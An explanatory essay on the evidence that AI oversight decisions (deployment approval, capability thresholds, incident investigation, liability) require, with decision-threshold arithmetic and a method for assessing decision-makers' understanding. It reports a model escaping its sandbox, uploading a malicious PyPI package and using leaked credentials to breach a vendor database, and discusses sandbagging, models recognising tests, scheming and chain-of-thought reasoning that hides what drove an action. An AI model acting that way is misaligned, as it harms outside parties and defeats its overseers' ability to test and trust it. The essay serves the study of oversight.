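# How much understanding of an AI model each oversight decision requires

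## What it means to understand a model, and who needs to

Overseeing artificial intelligence involves several kinds of decisions. A company decides whether to release a model. A safety team or a regulator judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability. After an accident, an investigator works out what went wrong, and a court may decide who pays. All of these people need to know something about the model, but not necessarily the same thing. It is hard to say how well each of them must understand its inner workings, because even the people who built it understand them only partly.

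An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers choose the general shape of the function (the architecture), the data, and the procedure that adjusts the weights. They do not choose the weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the procedure for the simplest case, where every example comes with a right answer, such as a picture of an animal together with the animal's name. Write f_w(x) for the answer that a network with weights w gives to input x, and y for the right answer. Training looks for the w that makes the average error over all n examples as small as possible:

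(1/n) × [error(f_w(x₁), y₁) + … + error(f_w(xₙ), yₙ)]

A learning algorithm starts from initial weights and changes them step by step to reduce the error. A language model first learns in much the same way, with ordinary text as the examples and the next word as the right answer. Later training rewards answers that people prefer or that automatic checks score highly.

That formula doesn't refer to how the function reaches its answers. Two sets of weights with the same error count as equally good, even if one works by a rule that a person could follow and the other by a tangle of partial cues. So training can produce a model that translates or writes software without anyone having written down a method for either. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that such systems are "grown more than they are built",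 a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah. He contrasts them with ordinary programs, such as a food-delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to.

A developer can print out every weight in a model but has trouble interpreting them. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. By the time of Amodei's essay, researchers had separated out more than 30 million recognisable concepts, or "features", in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Developers are in a similar position to a gardener who knows how water, light and a trellis affect a plant but cannot say why a particular branch grew to the left. The comparison was still in use in September 2026, when Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told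 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers are "sort of growing" their models and have much less power to design specific behaviours than the makers of traditional software.

### Five things one can know about a model

People disagree about whether a neural network can be explained. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) attributes much of this disagreement to people expecting different types of explanation. To compare decisions, it helps to separate five things a person might know about a model, running roughly from the surface inward: its behaviour, its stated reasons, its representations, its mechanisms and their causes in training. This is a working division, not an established scale in the field.

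One case from 2026 illustrates all five. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Anthropic examined this episode and three others in a September 2026 alignment assessment.

Behaviour is what the model did, and a good log is enough to establish it. Behavioural evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone, whether in a test or in real use. For example, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

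The model also gives reasons for its behaviour. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, at one point calling it "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Investigators can also stop the record midway and ask the model a question. Either kind of statement may leave out or misstate what drove the behaviour. Anthropic at first relied on the model's statements to explain the incident, and later wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on them.

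To find out what the model represents, researchers have to examine its internal computations. While a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the activations depend on the input, so the word "Dallas" in a question produces a different pattern from the word "Paris". Interpretability is the study of what these computations represent and why the model produces a given output. One interpretability tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of English. Anthropic ran it on the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of them, or 19%, the tool's description included a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because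 the tool's descriptions can contain fabrications.

A representation can also exist in a network without affecting the output. Knowing the mechanism means knowing which internal parts produce the output, and in what order. Amodei gives the example of a model answering a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers can check a claim like this by intervening on the features. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model started mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

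In the PyPI case, Anthropic looked for causes by resampling rather than by tracing a circuit of that kind. Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a record, often after editing the record, to see whether its behaviour changes. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, the investigators added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet kept it from uploading the package by its original route. Resampling thus identified a cause from outside the model. It showed which words in the record mattered, but not what happened inside the network.

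The last question is where in training a behaviour came from. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the source of a harmless oddity in the company's models, which had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". A reward signal in that personality's training had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and the metaphors spread to other modes. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning about the simulation but found no definitive root cause.

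The goblin figures are counts of words in outputs, so they are behavioural evidence, but they point to a cause in training. An investigator therefore doesn't have to work through the five in order, and may learn where a behaviour came from while knowing little about the mechanism that produces it.

### Who can see what

What a person can learn about a model depends first on the access its developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access, which ordinary subscribers have, lets someone send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Gray-box access adds some internal information. Outside testers have it if the developer also gives them, for example, log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each possible next word. White-box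 access is full access, including the activations and the ability to retrain the model. Developers have it for their own models, and anyone who downloads a model with public weights mostly has it too.

Other writers define the levels of access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists logits, the raw scores behind the model's output probabilities, alongside black-box access in the lightest of its four grades of audit. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box access" to mean logs, prompts and records of tool use, with no view into the model, and includes the training data and the whole training pipeline in "white-box access". A contract that promises "white-box access" may therefore give an auditor the weights but nothing about training, leaving little chance of finding out where a behaviour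 came from. It is better for the contract to list the items the auditor will receive.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the problem with a hypothetical incident. A financial firm deploys another company's model as an assistant, and the assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can review its logs and prompts but cannot inspect the model's internals. The model's provider can check whether somebody poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees the harmful outputs and has to infer the rest, with less confidence. The developer doesn't see everything either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often find behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

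### Four decisions

Someone approving a deployment has to decide whether the system will be safe enough in its setting. A model that drafts letters for a clerk to check might be acceptable, while the same model with access to the payment system would not be. The decision is usually supported by a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A hospital might argue, for instance, that a note-taking model is safe because a clinician reads and signs every note. A reason that would, if true, undermine a claim or a step in the argument is called a defeater. One defeater for the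 hospital's argument is that tired clinicians sign without reading. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists two separate categories of evidence that a safety case can use: behavioural evidence from testing and mechanistic evidence about the model's internal workings.

A narrower question is whether the model can do a specific dangerous thing. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks of tests and safeguards for increasingly capable models. Developers have to test for dangerous abilities because they cannot infer them from the training plan. How and why models acquire new abilities is often hard to predict "even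 for developers", according to the report's 2026 edition, as quoted in Computer Weekly. The tests need to show the most the model can do rather than what it usually does, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions with the guardrails removed.

A test for a dangerous ability can miss models that have it and flag models that don't. A test that misses three of ten models with the ability and flags one of twenty without it has a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%. A model can add to the misses by sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability, for example by handing in broken code when it can write a working cyberattack. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may write in its chain of thought that a scenario looks artificial, but it may also recognise a test and write nothing about it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety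 Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can already tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

After an incident, people want to know what happened and why, and these two questions can require quite different evidence. When members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic about its incidents, in a letter posted on the website of the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked for a complete timeline and the results of its resampling and belief-testing experiments. The timeline covers behaviour, while the experiments concern causes and what the model took to be true. A further question, easily confused with these, is how much a worrying transcript should change anyone's view of the risk in deployment. Anthropic treats it separately on its Alignment Science blog. An investigator could explain one event completely and still not know how often it would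 recur.

Liability determines who must pay for damage. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, which replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, and the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it, though the defendant may rebut the presumption. None of these steps requires an account of the model's internal mechanism.

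| Decision | Question | Direction | Reach | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a deployment | Will this system be safe enough in this setting? | Forward | All future use in that setting | Whoever wants to deploy, where a safety case is required |
| Judging a capability threshold | Can it do a certain dangerous thing? | Present ability, with future use in view | All future use, including misuse | Depends on the default in the rule |
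| Investigating an incident | What happened, and why? | Back | One event, or a short series | No fixed party; investigators must support each finding |
| Assigning liability | Who must bear the cost? | Back | One harm | The claimant, until a presumption shifts it |

For capability thresholds, the default determines what happens after an inconclusive test. The model passes if it counts as safe until a test reveals the ability, but it needs the stronger safeguards if the developer has to rule the ability out. It also matters whether the decision concerns future or past behavior. Whoever approves a deployment must reason about inputs that nobody has tried yet, whereas an investigator has a record of what happened, but only from one run.

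Lawmakers could set a single transparency requirement, under which every developer discloses a fixed set of information about its model, or explains its outputs to a fixed depth, regardless of how the information will be used. Amodei's essay contains a mild version, which would require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release, but would not yet require them to use it. Alternatively, lawmakers could set an evidence standard for each decision, specifying the kind, depth and reliability of evidence needed before someone may make it. Such a standard might require resampling before an investigator names a cause, for example, but not before a court awards damages. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, where they judge interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible.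 A clinician, for example, needs to know which features of a scan led to a diagnosis, while a policymaker needs a summary of the whole system. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels, which indicate how deeply auditors examined something and how far others can rely on the conclusion. At the lowest level, an auditor might report that three weeks of black-box testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. At the next level, the auditor might report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed the results. A regulator could also combine the two approaches by setting a common minimum for every model and requiring further evidence for particular decisions.

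## Working out how much evidence a decision needs

Anyone setting an evidence standard has to start with the decision, because the same finding about a model can settle one decision and make no difference to another. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that designers of safety tests first identify the decision process that will use the result, then the threat, then the abilities the threat requires, and last the level at which an ability counts as dangerous.

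For example, a bank that wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices should first name the decision and the person accountable for it. The head of payments can be accountable for deciding whether the agent may pay invoices without a human check for the next three months. "Is the agent safe?" is too vague a question, because no particular action follows from the answer.

The bank then states the claim its decision depends on, which is that the agent has no fault that would lead it to pay fraudulent invoices on a large scale. The claim applies to one version of the model with one set of permissions, and the bank has to reconsider it if either changes.

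The bank could approve a faulty agent or withhold a sound one, and it needs to estimate how much each error would cost. The cost depends on whether the bank can reverse the decision. If it approves a faulty agent, it can switch the agent off, so the error costs whatever the agent loses before somebody notices, less what the bank recovers. If it withholds a sound agent, it can approve the agent next quarter, so the error costs three months of savings rather than the savings from the agent's whole working life. Considering how to reverse a decision may also help the bank find better options, such as a trial with a daily limit on payments.

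It makes sense to ask what evidence could change the decision only after that. Often, some of the evidence people want could not change it.

### The approval threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent is unsafe, L the loss from approving an unsafe agent, and B the benefit forgone by withholding a safe one. L is an average, so it already allows for the chance that a fault never shows itself. If approving a safe agent and withholding an unsafe one cost nothing, the expected costs are:

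Approve: p × L

Withhold: (1 − p) × B

Approval is the cheaper choice when p × L < (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

p < B / (B + L)

Suppose a faulty agent would cost the bank $99 million and withholding a sound one would forgo $1 million. Approving the agent then has the lower expected cost only if the probability that it is faulty is below 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If the bank puts that probability at 5%, the expected cost is $4.95 million for approving the agent and $0.95 million for withholding it. The bank should withhold it unless new evidence brings the probability below 1%.

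Doctors have used this reasoning since the 1970s to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula, with the harm of treating a healthy person in place of B and the harm of leaving a sick one untreated in place of L. The required certainty varies widely with the stakes. In one study the paper reviews, doctors' choices in hypothetical cases implied that they would treat an unstable patient for tuberculous meningitis at a probability near zero, but would want a probability of almost 80% before treating a stable inpatient for tuberculosis elsewhere in the body. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis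 before giving chemotherapy.

### When a test is worth running

The bank could run an internal test, which looks for signs of the fault in the agent's activations. Out of 1,000 agents like this one, 50 would be faulty and 950 would be sound. If the test has a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%, it would clear 10 of the faulty agents and 855 of the sound ones. The probability that a cleared agent is faulty would be 10/865, or 1.16%. This is above the limit, so the bank should withhold the agent even after a clear result, as it would after an alarm. The test catches four out of five faulty agents, but it has no value for this decision because neither result would change it.

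With a miss rate of 10%, the test clears only 5 faulty agents, and the probability that a cleared agent is faulty falls to 5/860, or 0.58%. The bank can now approve a cleared agent. Its expected cost is $0.59 million, compared with $0.95 million without the test. Of the $0.59 million, $0.495 million comes from faulty agents that the test clears and $0.095 million from sound agents that it flags.

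*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the value of information as the expected result of the best choice with a piece of information minus the expected result of the best choice without it. For the better test, this is $0.36 million, which is the most the bank should pay for it. Improvements to a test can also be worthless until they reach a certain point. Reducing the miss rate from 20% to 18% would gain the bank nothing, but below about 17.3%, each further percentage-point reduction saves it $49,500 on average.

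If staff must release every payment the agent prepares, a faulty agent might cost only $9 million. The highest acceptable chance that the agent is faulty then rises to 10%, so an agent with a 5% chance of being faulty qualifies without any test.

| Loss from a faulty agent | Miss rate of the test | Limit for approval | Probability of a fault after a clear result | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
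|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 million | 20% | 1% | 1.16% | $0.95 million | $0.95 million |
| $99 million | 10% | 1% | 0.58% | $0.95 million | $0.59 million |
| $9 million | 10% | 10% | 0.58% | $0.45 million | $0.14 million |

In the last row, where the loss is $9 million, approval doesn't require a test. A free test would still reduce the expected cost, because an alarm would stop the bank from approving an agent that is probably faulty. An evidence standard sets the minimum evidence needed for approval, and a company may have good reason to gather more.

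A test can change the decision only if the initial probability lies between two limits, which de Rooij and colleagues call the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold. The bank would approve the agent even after an alarm if the probability were below the lower limit, and would withhold it even after a clear result if the probability were above the upper limit. The limits are about 0.11% and 8.3% for a loss of $99 million and the better test. A 20% miss rate lowers the upper limit for that loss to about 4.3%, just below the bank's initial probability of 5%. The limits are about 1.2% and 50% for a loss of $9 million and the better test.

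Gathering evidence also takes money and time. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) calculates when a further measurement is worth its cost if a benchmark leaves a decision open. In a screening task on materials data, measuring the property that mattered was the cheaper policy as long as one measurement cost less than 20.7% of what a wrong decision cost. In a similar task on chemical toxicity, the threshold was 1.18%. A rule such as "always run the deeper test" would have suited the first task much better than the second.

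The same reasoning applies to explanations of what a model is doing. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the facts of a case and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from that same information. An explanation can still help a person who cannot work out everything the facts imply, but whether it does has to be measured. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

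An audit assesses the model itself, so the model's internals may hold information that a single answer does not. Guo and colleagues tested this with two small models, only one of which they had trained on toxic comments. The auditor had to tell which was which from a list of the most important internal features. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the auditor's accuracy rose by only two percentage points with three features and four points with five, far less than was possible. The auditor was a language model standing in for a person, so the exact figures may differ for human auditors. Still, the experiment illustrates how an informative internal finding can do little for a decision if whoever receives it cannot use it.

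### Two tests with a shared weakness

A bank that has only the test with the 20% miss rate might add a second test of the same quality and approve the agent if both clear it. If the two tests miss faulty agents independently, only 4% of faulty agents get past both. After two clear results, the probability of a fault is 0.26%, and the expected cost falls to $0.38 million.

Now suppose that every faulty agent that passes one test also passes the other. The second test catches no further faults, but it still produces false alarms. Fewer sound agents pass both tests, while the same number of faulty ones do, so the probability of a fault after two clear results is 1.28%, slightly higher than after one. A bank that assumed the tests were independent would approve the agent based on the 0.26% figure. Its expected cost would be $1.17 million, which is more than if it had run no test.

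In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if the failures are perfectly correlated. Most real combinations fall in between, and it is hard to know where without looking at the cases each technique misses.

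Using different tools or teams doesn't guarantee independence. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and also found substantial shared failures.

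A model that recognises tests can give otherwise different tests a shared weakness. If it adopts one strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it, all the results depend on that strategy. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this limits how much any number of such tests can reveal together. An evaluator who wants a second test to add evidence should therefore choose one that would still work if whatever made the first test miss a problem were present.

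### Where the numbers come from

L and B are judgements about consequences, and the accountable person must take responsibility for them. Intuition is a poor guide to the threshold they imply. When researchers asked 28 health professionals in Rwanda how probable tuberculosis should be before they would treat it, the answer was 52.5%. De Rooij and colleagues report that thresholds calculated from the harms and benefits were between 2.7% and 11.9%. One likely reason for the gap is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. Someone who approves AI systems may have a similar bias, in either direction, depending on whether their organisation blames them more for accidents or for delays. Writing down L and B separately lets other people challenge each one.

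A regulator that sets a confidence threshold is weighing wrong approvals against wrong refusals, even if it never states the weights. If it demands 99% confidence in safety before approval, it has in effect decided that a wrong approval is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Courts make a comparable choice when they set a standard of proof.

The initial probability usually comes from experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts investigate a question, discuss it, and each give a best guess with a range. The organisers then combine the answers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends updating such estimates as test results come in, as the bank did with its 5%.

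Evaluators can measure a test's error rates only by trying it on models whose condition is already known. To measure the miss rate, they need a model that certainly has the fault, perhaps because somebody trained the fault into it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The false alarm rate is harder to measure because evaluators need models that are certainly acceptable. This rate also affects how much it means when a test finds no fault. If a procedure provokes harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, it catches most unsafe models, but a model that passes is no more likely to be safe than it was before the test.

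Kaur also gives a quick way to do the bank's calculation. A clear result multiplies the odds of a fault by the miss rate divided by one minus the false alarm rate. The bank's odds start at 1 to 19 and have to fall below 1 to 99, so the multiplier must be smaller than 19/99, or about 0.19. The two versions of the internal test have multipliers of 0.22 and 0.11, so only the second is low enough.

The same method gives the number of prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose a regulator considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a delay, and thinks a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. If an unsafe model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one half as often, the regulator needs at least 915 prompts without a harmful output to approve the model. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it needs 92,097. Passing a test with 10% miss and false alarm rates,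 like the bank's better one, provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output on a benchmark where an unsafe model fails once in a thousand prompts and an acceptable one half as often.

These figures assume that each prompt is an independent trial. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less evidence. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4, so a benchmark of 520 prompts is equivalent to about 150 independent ones. A hundred attempts by a human tester count as one trial if each attempt builds on the last.

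The bank can sometimes decide without agreeing on a single initial probability. Suppose its experts agree only that the chance of a fault lies between 2% and 8%. Even at 8%, a clear result from the better test leaves a 0.96% chance of a fault, so the bank can approve a cleared agent. If the range extends to 12%, a clear result could leave a 1.5% chance, and the bank should withhold the agent or look for stronger evidence.

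Reliability engineers have a more general version of this approach. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) takes every starting belief that fits what the assessor can justify, updates each on the evidence, and reports the worst answer. But which starting belief is worst depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, shows that an assessor who reuses the worst starting belief from one question for another will tend to be too optimistic.

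Excessive caution also does harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) argues that using uncertain models is generally better than having none, but warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no good reason. If the range of plausible numbers is wide enough to support both approval and refusal, the calculation can't settle the decision. The bank could then choose an option that is easy to reverse, such as the trial with a daily limit, and use it to learn more. It also needs some way to judge whether the person deciding understands the situation well enough.

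### A method for when the numbers run out

Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in safety cases at City St George's, University of London, has proposed making decision-makers' understanding of the risks part of the evidence. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) generalises a principle of British nuclear safety to mean that decision-makers should understand the risks well enough to decide and to accept responsibility. A long safety case used to be some evidence of this understanding, because somebody had to think it through to write it. AI tools can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody has thought through. People also tend to believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step, a bias known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

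Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turned the proposal into a working method in August 2026. It requires a decision-maker to understand four things:

- **The safety justification:** the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough.
- **The system in context:** the system itself and the surroundings in which it will operate. For the bank, this includes the agent's permissions, the payment software and the staff who watch it.
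- **The decision in its frame:** what the decision is for, and what follows if it is wrong.
- **The choice of frame:** why this is the decision to make. The bank might get its savings from better invoicing software, for instance, and never need to decide about an agent.

Barrett and colleagues treat the choice of frame as a prerequisite for the other three, because someone could master those three and still answer the wrong question.

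The method produces two documents. One, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It consists of a safety case and several further checks. Its writers show which evidence connects the argument to the real world. They identify simplifications that are false but, in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase, "true enough" for the purpose. They test whether the argument is coherent, and compare it with outside knowledge to find anything surprising. They also check whether the argument seems coherent only because the team left out awkward facts.

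The decision-maker writes the other document, the Personal Understanding Statement. Its main claim, which rests on the Understanding Basis, is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". To support this claim, the decision-maker has to show that they can reason about each of the four things, explain it, predict how it would respond to a change, challenge it, and say how it would need to be revised.

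Nobody can do all of this for every part of a large safety case, so the method distinguishes direct grasp from warranted deference. A decision-maker with direct grasp of a part can reconstruct and defend it alone. A decision-maker who relies on warranted deference can't do that, but knows what role the part plays and can give good grounds for trusting the people who produced it. For example, the head of payments need not be able to read activations, but would need more than an assurance that the technical team is happy. It would be enough to know that approval depends on the internal test having a miss rate below about 17%, and to have seen who measured the rate and on which models.

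Deference to experts has limits. A chief executive may defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that such a chain is sound. If a safeguard is entirely new, there may be no established expertise to defer to.

The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand. For each gap, they record how well they understand the item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If the decision doesn't depend on it, they can note the gap and leave it alone. Otherwise, they must close the gap, defer with a warrant, or not decide. Recording whether the decision depends on a gap serves the same purpose as calculating the value of information, but without probabilities. Both separate what could change the decision from what someone would only like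 to know.

### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tried the method over 12 weeks on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. A team of four, supported by a research leader and the method's developer, played the experts who build the case and the manager who has to decide. They focused on the risk of scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aim.

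The team was originally deciding whether to deploy the agent for general use in the company. It hoped to build on Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming, but that case covered use inside Google and set a far higher threshold for harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review led by Barrett, had also found serious problems with the case. So the team narrowed the decision to whether product developers could use the agent. It also added safeguards that do not depend on the agent's abilities or goals. These include checking all code before it enters the product and giving the robots physical limits that software cannot override.

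This case had a structure but almost no evidence, because most of the safeguards did not yet exist. The team therefore changed the decision again, so that the head of product development would decide at a project review whether to pay for building the safeguards and gathering the evidence, rather than whether to approve deployment. A mistake in this decision would cost money and could be reversed, so the decision requires much less certainty. The change also affected which gaps mattered, as some entries from the team's registers show.

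| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal architecture of Gemini 2.5 | Its role only | No, only its result matters | Record it |
| Faulty code in robots already sold | Partial | Not for funding, but yes for deployment | Record it for now |
| Claimed performance of the oversight safeguards | Its role only | Yes | Resolve, defer with a warrant, or do not decide |
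| How the overall risk target was derived | None | Yes | Resolve, defer with a warrant, or do not decide |
| Cost of declining or delaying deployment | None | Yes | Resolve, defer with a warrant, or do not decide |

The entry on the model's architecture is directly relevant to how closely an overseer must examine the model's internals. The team did not need to examine them because its safeguards check the code the agent writes and restrain the robot that runs it. An argument that the agent has no wish to cause harm would have depended far more on the internals. The team member who filled in the entry was not fully sure of it and added "IIUC" ("if I understand correctly").

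The threshold formula needs the last two entries. The case is meant to show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 figure. At that probability, a loss of $10 million has an expected cost of $1,000. If only money were at stake, a company that expected to gain more than $1,000 from the agent could accept a higher risk. The calculation also has to account for deaths, but the team did not assign them a monetary value. It also did not compare the cost of the safeguards with the benefit of the agent, although the project review had to decide how the two compared.

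Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method was practical and drove the engineering, and the record gives good support for this. For example, comparing the case with official British guidance on insider threats showed that the case had left out the possibility that the agent might influence employees or help an outsider get in. Writing the personal statements also forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped build. But the trial had no comparison group, so it's unclear how many of these problems an ordinary review would have found.

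Much of the method also remains untested. The team had no evidence on the new safeguards and did not analyze the remaining risk. Each member wrote a statement about only one of the four things, so no one had to show they understood the whole. The team designed tests in which a decision-maker would find errors planted in the analysis, or predict what would happen if the agent bypassed a check or the number of human overseers halved. Nobody took these tests, so it is not yet known whether they can distinguish someone who understands a safety case from someone who has only read it carefully.

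## What each kind of evidence about a model can show

The bank in the invoice example could calculate how useful its internal test was because it knew how often the test missed a faulty agent and how often it flagged a sound one. For most methods of examining a model, at least one of these rates is unknown. The methods also provide evidence about different questions, so one with low error rates may still be useless for a particular decision. For example, an accurate lie detector doesn't show why a model lies.

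### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, the tester gives the model a prompt, or a simulated workplace with files and tools, and records what it does. A person or a second model then grades the result. Testers can check the grading by comparing a sample of the grades with human judgements.

A clean record says little about failures that rarely happen. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

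(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that a model fails less than once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. For one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. If a person spent a minute checking each run, the first test would take 50 hours and the second 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. If one run fails, the tests need about 4,700 and 4.7 million runs instead. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a model that handles ten million conversations a day would fail about ten times a day.

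The 95% means that the procedure would mislead the tester at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being below the limit, since that also depends on how likely a fault was before testing.

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate such a rate by running the software. Installing several versions as backups doesn't solve the problem, because showing that they fail independently would take just as much testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion the same year. If an assessor knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone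 who needs more confidence needs evidence other than testing, such as a design simple enough to check.

The rule of three also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Before its 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within its scope. More runs of the older exercises would not have covered that case. The assumption also fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

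### The model's own account

Reading the chain of thought is an easy way to look for the reasons behind a model's action. A reader uses the text the model wrote before it acted to judge why it acted. The reader is often another model, because there is far too much text for people to read.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by adding something that could influence its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

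A model's chain of thought tends to be more informative when the task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out intermediate steps. But as models improve, fewer tasks are that hard. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

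An investigator can also interrupt the record to ask the model a follow-up question about its reasons. Investigators usually check the answer by repeating the question, rewording it, and looking for contradictions.

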